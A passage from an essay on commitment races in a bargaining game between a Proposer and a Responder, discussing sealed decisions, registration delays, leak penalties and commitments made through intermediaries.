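The decisions must be sealed because otherwise the Proposer could announce early that he would never withdraw, to try to frighten her into withdrawing first. To discourage leaks, anyone who learns a decision before the delay ends can cancel the commitment.

The delay makes a hasty clash less likely, but it gives each side a reason to register first and to demand more. If the Responder can register a demand for 9 before the Proposer registers anything, the Proposer gets 1 dollar by withdrawing his own demand and nothing by keeping it. The Responder takes little risk, since she can still withdraw if she learns something alarming during the delay. The Proposer could make her demand unprofitable by keeping his own often enough, as Yudkowsky recommends, but some clashes would then return.

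Further races can start during the delay. A side that seals its decision immediately seems determined to keep its demand, so both sides might rush to seal theirs. Under the proposal, nobody may therefore seal a decision until part of the delay has passed. Commitments made outside the system or through an intermediary are harder to prevent. The Proposer could publicly announce that he will keep his demand, and could pay someone else to seal and submit that decision for him. If the intermediary is known to be reliable and never reveals the message's contents, nobody can cancel the commitment, but the Responder has good reason to believe it before the delay is over.
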